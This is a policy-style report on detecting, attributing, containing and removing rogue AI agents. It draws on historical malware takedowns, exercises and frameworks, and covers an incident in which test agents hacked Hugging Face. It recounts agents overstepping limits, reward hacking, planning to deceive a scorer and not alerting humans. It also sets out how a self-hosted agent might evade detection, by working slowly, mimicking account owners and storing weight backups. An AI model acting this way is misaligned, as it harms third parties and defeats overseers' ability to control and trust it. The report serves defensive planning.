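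The finding about speed is less likely to apply to a self-hosted copy trying to stay in operation. Attackers using ARTEX can risk being noticed because they have many targets and losing access to one matters little. A self-hosted copy could have good reason to work slowly, use one account at a time and avoid anything resembling a decoy. Current models may not be good at this, but CISA's cases are poor evidence either way because they all involve people who wanted quick results.

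Human operators also leave traces, such as the more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles that researchers had found exposed on the internet by early November. An agent with no operator doesn't need a console. It may also choose odd targets and take things that nobody would sell, so investigators who rank alerts by the value of the data at risk could overlook it.

Amazon observed a campaign that was closer to a self-sustaining agent. The attackers stole keys to commercial AI services and used them to run the models that looked for more keys. People organised the operation, but an agent could in principle get computing power the same way. A company that noticed unexplained charges on its AI account might then have the earliest evidence of it.

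The table shows which traces might remain when an agent writes new code and uses legitimate accounts.

| Trace | Who could see it | When it might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts of activity | The victim | The agent works slowly |
| Unusual use of an account | The victim and the service that runs the account | The agent copies the owner's habits |
| Calls to a model provider | The provider and whoever monitors the network | The agent uses a self-hosted copy |
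| Heavy use of rented processors | The cloud company | The agent runs on hardware that its operator owns |

A commercial AI provider receives every request to the models it runs. A company that rents out processors can see who pays for them and how heavily they are used, but it would have trouble telling a self-hosted rogue agent from an ordinary customer. A cybersecurity agency could help by matching a victim's report to a suspicious account at a cloud company, if the victim and the company had both told it what they knew.

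### Missing records and failed reconstructions

In May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry and universities took part in a NIST workshop on AI incidents. NIST published the findings on 2 November (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). They are expert opinion about where current methods would fail, not measurements of how often they do.

Ordinary monitoring covers networks, computers and user accounts, but ExecutiveGov reports that it may not capture prompt injections, changes in a model's behaviour or unauthorised actions by an agent. A log might show that an account deleted a database at 14:02, but not whether the agent misread its task, followed an instruction hidden in a document or treated the database as an obstacle. Participants wanted systems to record what happens inside the agent as it works, including the steps that led to each action.

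Such records can include medical details, passwords and confidential plans from an agent's prompts and outputs, so a complete archive would attract thieves. MeriTalk reports that participants recognised this conflict between keeping records and protecting sensitive information. A company could reduce the risk by encrypting full records and deleting them after a few months, but several of the victims in 2026 took about that long to learn of a break-in.

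Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident. Analysts can usually run malware on an isolated computer and watch it do the same thing again. But a language model's output is normally partly random, so the same agent may act differently when given the same task. The websites it visited may have changed since the incident, and the provider may have updated the model.

Repeating the task many times helps only if the behaviour is fairly common. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For behaviour that appears in one run in 200, investigators would need about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so twenty runs without misbehaviour would be only weak evidence that the agent is safe. Doing 600 runs is practical for a five-minute task but very expensive for one that lasts several days.

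The workshop's third concern, that responders may isolate only a single machine, is partly a detection problem. If they disconnect only the computer where someone first noticed the agent, the agent's accounts at online services still work, and another copy may be able to use them. Participants recommended basing containment on permissions, so that responders revoke everything the agent is authorised to do, wherever it is running. This requires a list of the agent's accounts and access tokens, which many organisations do not keep.

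Much of the evidence belongs to other companies, such as the model's developer, a cloud provider or a reseller. The participants wanted contracts to require access to records and prompt notification. That would help a company investigate an agent it had bought, but a company attacked by a stranger's agent has no contract to rely on.

### A state, a criminal or nobody

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an attack. Investigators usually combine technical clues, such as the tools and servers an intruder used, with the choice of victims and what the intruder did with the stolen data. They may also have intelligence from informants or intercepted communications. Attribution can take months, and the result is often a judgement with a stated level of confidence.

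Technical clues are weaker when attackers share frameworks. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to a group aligned with China, and South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, carried out mostly with ARTEX, iAfrica reports. An investigator who finds ARTEX on a server therefore can't tell from that alone whether the intruder was a spy or a thief. The model is also a weak clue. According to the FBI, Chinese models are the most common choice among ARTEX users, partly because they are cheap and have few apparent restrictions, which would appeal to attackers in any country.

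Even so, the Korean arrests show that investigators can find people who attack through agents. A person has to rent and pay for servers and do something with what the agent steals. If the intruder is a rogue agent on its developer's machines, the trail should lead to the developer, as an OpenAI address in Hugging Face's evidence eventually did. A self-hosted copy acting for nobody would be harder to identify, because investigators would have to show that no person had instructed it, and failing to find an instruction may only mean that someone deleted it.

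An attacker could also exploit this uncertainty. A government caught using an agent against a rival's power grid could claim that the agent had acted on its own. The claim would be hard to disprove without records from the machines that ran the model, and the accused government might control those machines.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which explored how senior officials might react to this uncertainty. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior officials,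 10 were current or former government staff and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The participants had to recommend a response even though nobody knew who was responsible.

The second turn was set a week later. The participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. The agents had begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown. The participants then reconsidered their earlier advice and recommended what to do next.

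Their preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for a forceful response and measures to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad international coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible. If the attacker was a rogue AI agent, they thought the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. They judged these responses incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

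Some measures, which the participants called "no-regret" options, made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But fear of further attacks pushed participants towards more aggressive action, even when it would be disruptive. In a real crisis, officials might take such action before they learn who was responsible.

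The participants also said they would have wanted ways to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, find its origin or owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack, all in place beforehand. Many noted that most of the people with the necessary skills work at AI companies, so the government might need their help. In every run, participants wanted an existing back channel to China, backup systems for essential services and a means of attacking the rogue agent. Their ideas for attacking it ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some favoured asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others worried that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

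A tabletop exercise like this can reveal questions that nobody is ready to answer and conflicts between plans. The main finding is fairly convincing because the conflict over China follows from the choices themselves and does not depend on exactly how the attack happens. Four groups also had similar disagreements, which makes it less likely that one forceful participant produced the result.

The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, or whether any of the responses would work. RAND's researchers wrote the scenario to emphasise loss of control and changed it slightly between runs. They supplied the answer to the attribution question after a week. Real investigators might need months or reach the wrong conclusion. The exercise did not test what officials would do if the evidence stayed ambiguous. The participants had no real forces to command and faced no consequences for a mistake.

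The exercise also did not test whether CISA could lead the response. Smith and colleagues list five parts of the government that they invited participants from, and CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, is not among them. Participants did use that department's list of critical infrastructure sectors when deciding what to protect.

### What the developer's logs can settle

When a developer is running the agent, investigators may be able to settle attribution much faster from the logs than through a conventional investigation. The logs can contain the operator's instructions, every page the agent read, the reasoning it wrote as it worked and each command it issued. An investigator can look for an order to attack. If there is none, they can check whether the agent read a hostile instruction, and then when its plan changed.

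A victim sees only the commands that reach its own systems. To Hugging Face, the agent that mistook its eviction for heavy traffic might have looked like a patient attacker planning to return, and Hugging Face could have learned otherwise only from OpenAI's transcript. An agency that collected logs from every victim would see more of the commands, but the logs still wouldn't show why the agent issued them.

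The logs also need checking, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its actions, and agents have tampered with records. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as an unverified claim, and to rely on logs that the receiving system creates and the agent cannot alter. The victim's records show what happened and the developer's may explain why, so they are most useful together. A developer also has an interest in how an investigation ends, so an agency or independent reviewer should see the original transcripts as well as the company's summary.

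If an attacker uses a company's stolen API key to run an agent on a commercial model, the provider's logs will show the attacker's instructions under that company's name. Investigators would see that a person was directing the agent but could identify the wrong person.

Someone also has to ask the right developer. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends that developers create channels through which outside victims can report an incident. This recommendation is sensible and easy to follow, but a victim often won't know which company to contact. An agency could send the technical details of the incident to every major developer and ask each to search its logs.

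### Published models and missing logs

Asking a model's developer for records of an agent's activity may fail if the model's weights are published, because the developer does not receive a record of what the model does after someone downloads it. Some people use published models through a hosting company, which may keep logs but may be in a country that will not share them. If the model runs on the operator's own hardware or on rented processors, the only detailed records may be the ones the agent's control program saves. The agent could delete these if it has access to the machine that stores them.

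Investigators would then have to find the machine and preserve it before anyone switched it off. Its memory might still hold the agent's recent messages, and its disk might contain the original instructions. CISA advises organisations to practise capturing both. A fingerprint of the weights could show which published model the agent was using and whether someone had altered the file. The model's developer or AISI could then test how that model behaves, although the tests might not reproduce the incident and would not reveal what the agent's operator had asked it to do.

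Without the machine, an agency would have to rely on what is most probable. The self-hosted agents known to have attacked anyone so far had human operators, so police should look for an operator and trace the payments for the servers. Such a probability is a reasonable basis for opening an investigation but a weak one for accusing a foreign government. Until investigators had better evidence, it would be safest for officials to say that the culprit was unknown, while CISA and the NCSC helped victims with measures that work against any intruder.

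## Shutting an agent down and removing its copies

Victims can lock an AI agent out of their systems without knowing who sent it. Stopping the agent altogether is harder, because someone has to get access to the machines that run it. Defenders have stopped malware by taking over the domains it contacts, using an off switch in its code, or deleting it remotely with a court's permission. These methods have been much better at limiting harm than at removing every copy.

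### Conficker and the domains it contacted

Malware often uses a domain name to find the server that sends it instructions. Defenders can seize the name or redirect it to a server of their own, known as a sinkhole, so the attacker can no longer send it instructions.

Conficker, a worm that began spreading in November 2008, exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. A security company estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Conficker's author tried to make it impractical to block the domains the worm used to get new code. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the Department of Homeland Security, explains that early versions generated 250 possible domain names a day. Defenders had to block all of them, because the author needed to register only one to send out new code.

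An informal group with no official sponsor took on this work. Its members included Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide. In February 2009 the author released a new version, which reached nearly a million of the infected machines despite the group's efforts. From 1 April that version generated 50,000 domain names a day, and the group had less than three weeks to arrange blocks with more than 100 countries. It largely succeeded, but blocking even 99.99% of the names would leave five open every day.

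Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed thought the effort against Conficker had kept the worm's author from controlling the infected machines. The Conficker Working Group saw its failure to clean those machines as its biggest shortcoming. SecurityWeek reported that at least four million internet addresses were still trying to reach Conficker's domains in 2011. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years after defenders had redirected the domains, although the attackers had abandoned the worm. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Some internet providers may have seen little reason to contact customers about a worm that no longer received orders.

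### WannaCry's off switch

WannaCry, the ransomware worm of May 2017, tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name before it encrypted a computer's files. If it got an answer, it stopped. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the unclaimed name on the first day of the outbreak to track the worm, not knowing that this would stop it. By the usual estimate, WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and it would probably have reached many more without this off switch.

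Registering the domain did not recover any encrypted files or remove the worm from infected machines, some of which kept contacting the domain long afterwards. It also did not protect computers whose network restrictions kept them from reaching the domain. Versions of the worm without the check soon appeared. Defenders were lucky that the author had included an off switch anyone could use, and an agency can't count on having one.

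### Deleting PlugX

According to the US Justice Department, hackers backed by the Chinese government used a version of the PlugX malware to steal information from computers in the United States, Europe and Asia. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over one of the addresses from which the malware received commands. SecurityWeek reported that about 2.5 million internet addresses contacted it over six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 doing so each day.

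This version of PlugX had a command that made it delete itself. Sekoia could have sent the command to every infected machine, but it left the decision to each country's police and cybersecurity authorities, as The Record reported. The authorities gave Sekoia a list of networks it could clean, because a computer in one country may connect to the internet through another country.

In an international campaign to remove the PlugX malware, 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 were interested in having them cleaned, and ten went ahead, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The campaign sent 59,475 deletion commands to 5,539 IP addresses. In the United States, the FBI tested the command, obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025, and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. At least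 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the malware's server since September 2023, according to Vumetric's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025).

Even if the two totals do not overlap, they add up to fewer than 10,000, about a tenth of the addresses that had been contacting Sekoia each day. The comparison is rough because several computers can share an address and one computer can use several addresses in turn. PlugX could also survive on USB drives and on networks with no internet connection. According to The Hacker News (2024), Sekoia had a way to clean drives that were plugged in at the time, but the campaign mainly used the simpler deletion command because it was less intrusive.

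The FBI's 2021 removal of web shells from Microsoft Exchange servers had similar limits. The Justice Department warned that owners might still have to patch their software and expel the intruders.

### An agent on its developer's machines

If an agent is running on its developer's own computers, the developer can end the run, cut the network connection and cancel the agent's credentials. If a criminal is directing the agent through a commercial service, the provider can close the account. The criminal may then open another account or switch to a published model, so police also need to find the criminal.

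A developer's shutdown can still take days, as OpenAI's did in July. To act faster, a developer needs an up-to-date list of everything running on the same model and a shutdown control that the agents cannot reach.

A cybersecurity agency could do little at this stage except find the right developer and make sure somebody there responds. It would have more to do afterwards, when the victims had to clean up what the agent had left behind.

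### A self-hosted copy

Seizing a domain may not stop a self-hosted copy of an agent. The copy has its goal, its notes and the model on its own machine, so it can choose its next step without contacting anyone. Losing the domain might cut it off from other copies or from a source of income, but it could carry on with something else.

Malware can also operate without a central server. The later versions of Conficker could communicate directly with one another, according to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, and that network remained after the final version removed itself. The infected machines still depended on the malware's author for new code.

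Some agents depend on something defenders can seize. If an agent calls a commercial model, the model's provider is in effect its control server. Most machines infected by Guan and colleagues' worm relied on a few others with processors suitable for running the model, so disconnecting all of those at once would leave the rest without a model to control them.

A developer could also build in an off switch similar to WannaCry's, for example by making the agent's control program shut down unless it obtains fresh permission every hour. This could stop an agent that had moved to another computer with its control program intact. But anyone who downloads a published model can run it with a different program, and a capable agent might remove the check. Defenders could also use prompt injection against the agent by planting instructions to stop, but a model that reliably ignores hostile instructions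 would probably ignore these too.

Defenders can act more effectively by targeting the processors an agent needs. A self-hosted copy of a large model runs on expensive hardware that somebody is usually paying for, whereas a home computer could stay infected with Conficker for years at no noticeable cost to its owner. Once a cloud company knows which customer is running the copy, it can stop the server and lock the account within minutes. If the agent is using a stolen account, the real owner has a strong reason to help because the bill is large.

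Payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze the money that pays for the servers. Network operators can block traffic to a hosting company that refuses to act. These companies can often act under their own terms of service, without a court order, if they find the evidence convincing. Before shutting down the machine, the cloud company should copy its memory and disk for investigators and store the copy securely, since it may contain everything needed to restart the agent.

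Many of these companies will be abroad. PlugX was an easy case for international cooperation, because the malware was well known, the deletion command already existed and Sekoia did most of the work. Even so, only ten countries cleaned their networks. A foreign company or court would find it harder to assess a request to shut down a paying customer's server on the grounds that its software may not be acting on anyone's behalf.

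Removing all the copies at about the same time would also help. As an invented example, suppose 100 copies are running and responders have a 95% chance of removing each one. On average, five would survive, and the chance of removing all 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the survivors doubled every 13 days, as in the first row of the illustrative budget, there would be 100 again in about eight weeks. Responders would need about a 99.9% chance of removing each copy to have a 90% chance of removing them all in one attempt.

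These calculations assume that each removal succeeds or fails independently. In practice, one uncooperative hosting company might host ten copies. This grouping makes complete success more likely than the formula suggests if every company cooperates, but a single refusal could leave many copies running. A second operation a week later might remove most of those copies if they had not changed their methods by then.

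As smaller models improve, controlling access to processors will become a less effective way to stop an agent. A copy running on a gaming computer in somebody's home has no cloud account to close, and removing it would be more like cleaning up the Conficker worm.

### Adapting during the response

Malware follows its author's instructions, and the author responds to defenders by releasing new versions. When defenders blocked Conficker's domains, each infected machine kept generating domain names with the same formula until it received new code. The author released five main versions in about five months, so defenders usually had weeks to study each version before the next.

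The most important difference between removing malware and removing an AI agent is that the agent might adapt during the response. If one copy lost its server, another might work out why, abandon every account connected with that server and rent a machine from a different company. A list of accounts that responders drew up in the morning could be out of date by the afternoon.

So far there is only indirect evidence that agents can evade removal. Guan and colleagues' worm varied its approach, but nobody was trying to remove it. One agent in AISI's tests considered returning under another identity. An agent that Hugging Face had evicted simply waited.

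Human intruders adapt too, and agencies and security companies regularly evict them. When intruders notice that an account has stopped working, they try another or return through a back door they left earlier. Responders therefore try to map all of an intruder's accounts and back doors quietly, then close them all at the same time. They could use the same method against an AI agent. If agents are no better at evading removal than a skilled human team, existing practice should work reasonably well.

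Responders who evict a human intruder remove that person from only one victim's network. The intruder still has a computer, is often in a country that will not make an arrest, and may return the following week. Hugging Face likewise removed the agents only from its own network. To remove a self-hosted agent completely, responders would also have to shut down the machines it runs on. This is more ambitious, but may be easier in one respect, because those machines may belong to a commercial hosting company that would cooperate.

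An agent could also have many copies working around the clock and could read a victim's entire incident plan in seconds. But current agents make mistakes that a professional intruder would avoid. Copies of the same model also differ less from one another than human teams do and are likely to share weaknesses, so a decoy that fools one copy may fool hundreds.

An experiment could measure how much harder an AI agent is to remove than a conventional worm or a human team. Researchers would give all three the same starting access to copies of the same network, then have experienced responders try to evict each one. The most useful measurements would be how many footholds survived the first sweep, how long the intruder took to establish a new one, and whether it was still there a month later. If agents usually needed a day to recover and responders needed an hour to act, adaptation would be manageable.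 If agents needed an hour and responders a day, responders would need automatic defences or control of the agent's hardware.

Such an experiment would need many runs, because agents vary from one attempt to the next, and current models, because agents are improving quickly. It would also have to include self-hosted copies outside the victim's network, or it would test only eviction. CISA could already contribute some evidence by comparing return rates for intruders who used AI agents and those who did not. But humans direct the agents in these cases, so the comparison would not show how well an agent recovers by itself.

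### Gruetzemacher's framework

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers the most detailed proposal for matching the response to the kind of incident. It covers loss of control in the strict sense, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher argues that governments need response plans for the extremely costly cases, but can deal with the impossible ones only by preventing them. For example, every large power station could have a physical shutdown control that no cyberattack could bypass.

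The response has two stages. Containment stops the incident by cutting the AI system off from what it needs to operate, which may include data centres, networks, robots, factories or electricity. Neutralisation then removes the threat before anyone restores these resources. If a government reconnected a network that still held working copies, the incident could begin again.

Gruetzemacher also separates accidental incidents from adversarial ones. In an accidental incident, nothing deliberately resists human control. For example, many AI systems might react to one another faster than people can supervise them, as trading programs can during a sudden market crash. For accidental incidents, he recommends circuit breakers that automatically separate the systems and allow a quick restart. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading during steep falls, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when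 readings exceed safe limits. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Gruetzemacher recommends responding with a series of escalating measures, with more severe measures requiring approval from more senior officials. Each measure stays in place until investigators confirm that the system can no longer escape. He adapts the idea from nuclear strategy, but here escalation is mainly meant to keep the response proportionate and, to a lesser extent, to send the opponent a signal.

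He sorts the measures into three classes by how much they would disrupt.

| Class | Disruption | Adversarial example | Accidental example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more than a single data centre | Isolating the affected system | Automatic off switch at one company |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | Shutting down parts of a network or denying computing power | Emergency shutdown order from a regulator |
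| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdown across several countries |

Every known incident of 2026 needed only Class 0 measures. Gruetzemacher's threshold for the higher classes is that the harm from the incident should be about as great as the harm the measures would cause. This is sensible, but officials would have to estimate both harms early in a crisis, when they would know least about them.

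Gruetzemacher's description of a "self-exfiltration window" is probably the most useful part for a cybersecurity agency. This is the short period after a capable system has escaped but before it has established spare copies elsewhere. During this period, the system still depends on a few computers and network connections that responders can identify, so a phone call to one cloud company might end the incident. He contrasts this with a swarm of less capable agents spread across cloud services and home devices. Each agent would be fairly easy to remove, but the whole swarm would be hard to eradicate, as Conficker was.

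Gruetzemacher's account of neutralisation is more speculative. An agent might divide its weights among thousands of home devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the agent once it finds reports suggesting that governments are relaxing their controls. He concedes that this might need too much computing power and run too slowly to be practical. An agent could more easily put a backup of its weights in ordinary cloud storage and schedule a task to rent a server in six months. Responders would therefore have to search for stored copies as well as running ones.

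The line between accidental and adversarial cases is less clear than in the table, as Gruetzemacher partly acknowledges. The agents in the July attack got round OpenAI's limits and broke into another company, which looks adversarial, but they did so during a test in which they had been asked to hack. Investigators could take days to work out which kind of case it was, so a company should probably use automatic circuit breakers for both. When agents began probing OpenAI's internal network in June, a circuit breaker could have stopped the run without anyone judging their motives.

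False alarms can also trigger automatic measures. Halting one test needlessly wastes some computing time, but halting a national network needlessly could kill people. Gruetzemacher therefore considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2. His framework leaves out detection and verification, although officials could hardly choose between its branches without them. Nobody has yet tested the framework in a real incident.

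### RAND's three last resorts

The extreme end of Gruetzemacher's scale draws on Vermeer's 2025 RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. Vermeer assumes that an AI system has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and is an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examines three measures that the United States might in theory take quickly and alone. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed the study, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

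One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The electromagnetic pulse could cause a voltage surge in wires and damage connected electronics. But each explosion would create a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 weapons. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with a pause between explosions to let the atmosphere recover.

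The damage is also hard to predict. A windowless building with metal siding can reduce the strength of the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may have comparable protection. The power grid would probably suffer more, which might cut off the agent's electricity but would also cut off power to hospitals and water supplies. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer points out that if officials knew which data centres to target, they could cut the power to those centres instead.

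The purpose of a worldwide internet shutdown would be to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer considers three ways to disable it. One is for major network operators to stop announcing the routes that traffic follows. But most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and the US government would need control of nearly all of them at once.

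Another way would be to disable the root servers at the top of the domain name system. This is more practical because only twelve organisations run them, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But other servers keep copies of their data, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An agent could also avoid domain names by using numerical addresses, which are inconvenient for people but not for software.

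The third method is to disconnect undersea cables and internet exchange points, the buildings where networks connect to each other. Much of the world's traffic passes through them. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic. However, there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the agent, and people would then have to find and remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

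The last option is to fight the agent with specialised AI. One kind of program, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread quickly and use up computing power so that the rogue agent had less. Another would find and delete the agent's copies. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options, partly because the defenders' AI could use whole data centres while the rogue agent would have to steal computing power. But nobody has built them. The second kind would also need enough freedom to defeat a capable opponent, and people might then lose control of it as well.

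Gruetzemacher would use these programs mainly to neutralise an agent that other measures had already contained. That seems more realistic, because a contained agent would have fewer chances to copy itself while the hunter program looked for it. Controlling the hunter program would still be a problem.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, even if a government accepted enormous damage. They would work only if all the assumptions he examines held, and several probably wouldn't. His conclusion applies to an extreme case, and he deliberately left out local measures such as dividing a network or cutting power to a data centre. It is therefore weak evidence that responders couldn't remove a few hundred self-hosted copies, though it does give them a good reason to act before there are millions.

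### Who could give the orders

CISA and the NCSC could help with most of the smaller steps but could order very few of them. The table lists who would probably have to decide.

| Step | Who would have to act or approve | What a cybersecurity agency could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an agent on its developer's machines | The developer | A warning and evidence from victims |
| Close a cloud account or freeze a payment account | The company, or a court if it refuses | The account's details and a technical assessment |
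| Delete copies from other people's computers | Courts and police in each country | Testing of the removal method and advice to owners |
| Shut down a cloud region or part of a national network | Senior ministers or the president, where the law allows it | Advice on whether it would work and what else it would disrupt |
| Shut down the internet worldwide | Many governments and network operators | Technical coordination |
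| Use nuclear weapons to create an electromagnetic pulse | The head of government or state who controls them | Almost nothing |

An agency would contribute to the higher steps mainly by giving an honest estimate of whether they were necessary. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence that the threat is real before any Class 2 shutdown, but doubts that officials could reach that confidence quickly. The agency might have to tell a president that it did not know how many copies existed or whether cutting the power would stop them.

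Vermeer suggests that advance planning with foreign governments and companies could allow less drastic measures, such as simultaneous action against particular data centres in several countries. The Conficker volunteers learned a similar lesson on a much smaller scale. They had relied on personal contacts to alert the US government, and later recommended an official channel for early warnings.

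## Finding and correcting the cause of the behaviour

A malware investigation usually ends with a flaw to patch and sometimes a culprit to pursue. In early July 2026, OpenAI patched the flaw that had let agents take over Artifactory, the internal server they used to download software packages. The day after testing resumed, agents exploited a different flaw in the same product and regained internet access.

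The first patch did not change the agents' tendency to look for a way out. A tendency like this is in a model's weights, so every copy has it, although instructions and safeguards affect how often it appears. If the tendency came from training, investigators have to examine the training as well as the break-in.

### Transcripts, the model and its training

According to The Decoder, METR wants such an inquiry to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) also warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. She recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, so that staff know what to do with it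 during the investigation.

OpenAI and the outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research had very different evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Evidence | What it can show | What the outside reviewers had | What OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and messages | What the agents did, and the reasons they wrote down | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | These and the rest of its logs |
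| The model | Whether it behaves differently when conditions change | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model | The internal model, which it had deactivated |
| Training records | Where the behaviour came from | None, because training was outside the agreed scope | Records of past training runs |

OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way contains too many agents that attacked and too few that did something else. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts that it had selected because the agents had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues significantly revised their report as a result.

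Investigators could not run the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Locking the model away was sensible containment, but it ruled out the most direct way to test an explanation of the behaviour. With access, investigators could, for example, have given the model a task it was able to solve and checked whether it still looked for help from other agents.

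Only OpenAI examined the training. It reviewed the written reasoning from millions of past runs and found that, during one of the internal model's training runs, agents increasingly probed systems they had no permission to explore. In one case, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got into where the original was stored and copied it.

The agent got a high score for this, so the behaviour could become more common through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only the result, it rewards successful cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, as much as honest work.

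OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company had little reason to invent a fault in its own training. But no outsider has checked it, and a rising rate of cheating during training does not prove that the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had not learned to cheat. A better test would be to retrain the model from an earlier point without the tasks that rewarded cheating and compare the two versions, though this would be expensive for a large model.

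### What the agents wanted

Both investigations concluded that the agents were trying to pass their test, and neither describes a wish to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking there for solutions to their tasks, which is also how Fortune explained the attack in July. Wijk and colleagues instead think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked.

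To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents had worked out within about four hours how to calculate the flag for any task. However, the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check whether they had used the intended flaw. They therefore wanted to fake a legitimate break-in, and thought Hugging Face might hold clues about what the scorer would accept.

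The reviewers used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The reviewers did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to separate.

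The disagreement is partly about emphasis. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published with the technical report, also describes agents that were still attacking days after they had the flag because of what they believed about the scorer. Their belief was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, and they could have passed by submitting it.

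Many of the agents were trying to work out how someone would judge them and to satisfy that judge by deception, so keeping the answers off the internet would not have been enough to correct the behaviour. A developer has to worry that a model with this habit will also use deception to pass the tests of its repair.

Agents also influenced one another. One had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack. A few refused because they considered it unethical.

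Ignorance of the rules is a poor explanation for the behaviour, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. They found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

### Faulty tests or a faulty model

According to TechRadar, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to problems with the tests, including operational failures and faults in the harness (the software surrounding the model). This explanation is more convincing for Anthropic than it would be for OpenAI, because Anthropic's models were given instructions that described an offline simulation. An agent that takes its targets to be simulated may attack a real company without intending to.

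OpenAI's tests were faulty too. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the board. Many gave up on the intended method and kept looking for another.

The company had also left out safeguards it uses in its products. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests. OpenAI did not name the model in its summary, so the result may not apply to the one that led the attack.

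Even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough when so many agents are running. Suppose a test uses 20,000 agents and one in 20 would break into a system outside its limits. The improvement would cut the number of such agents from 1,000 to ten, but even one agent can lead many others. In July, a single agent started the main message board, and hundreds of others followed.

Faulty tests explain why the agents had the opportunity and motive to cheat, but they don't explain as well why most of them did while a few in the same conditions refused. There were faults in training too. OpenAI describes an agent that had to set the time on a social media post through a page with no control for it. The agent gained administrator access to its computer, changed the time and received a reward. The broken task taught the model that breaking out worked, so the test and the model were both at fault.

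### Training-safe recovery

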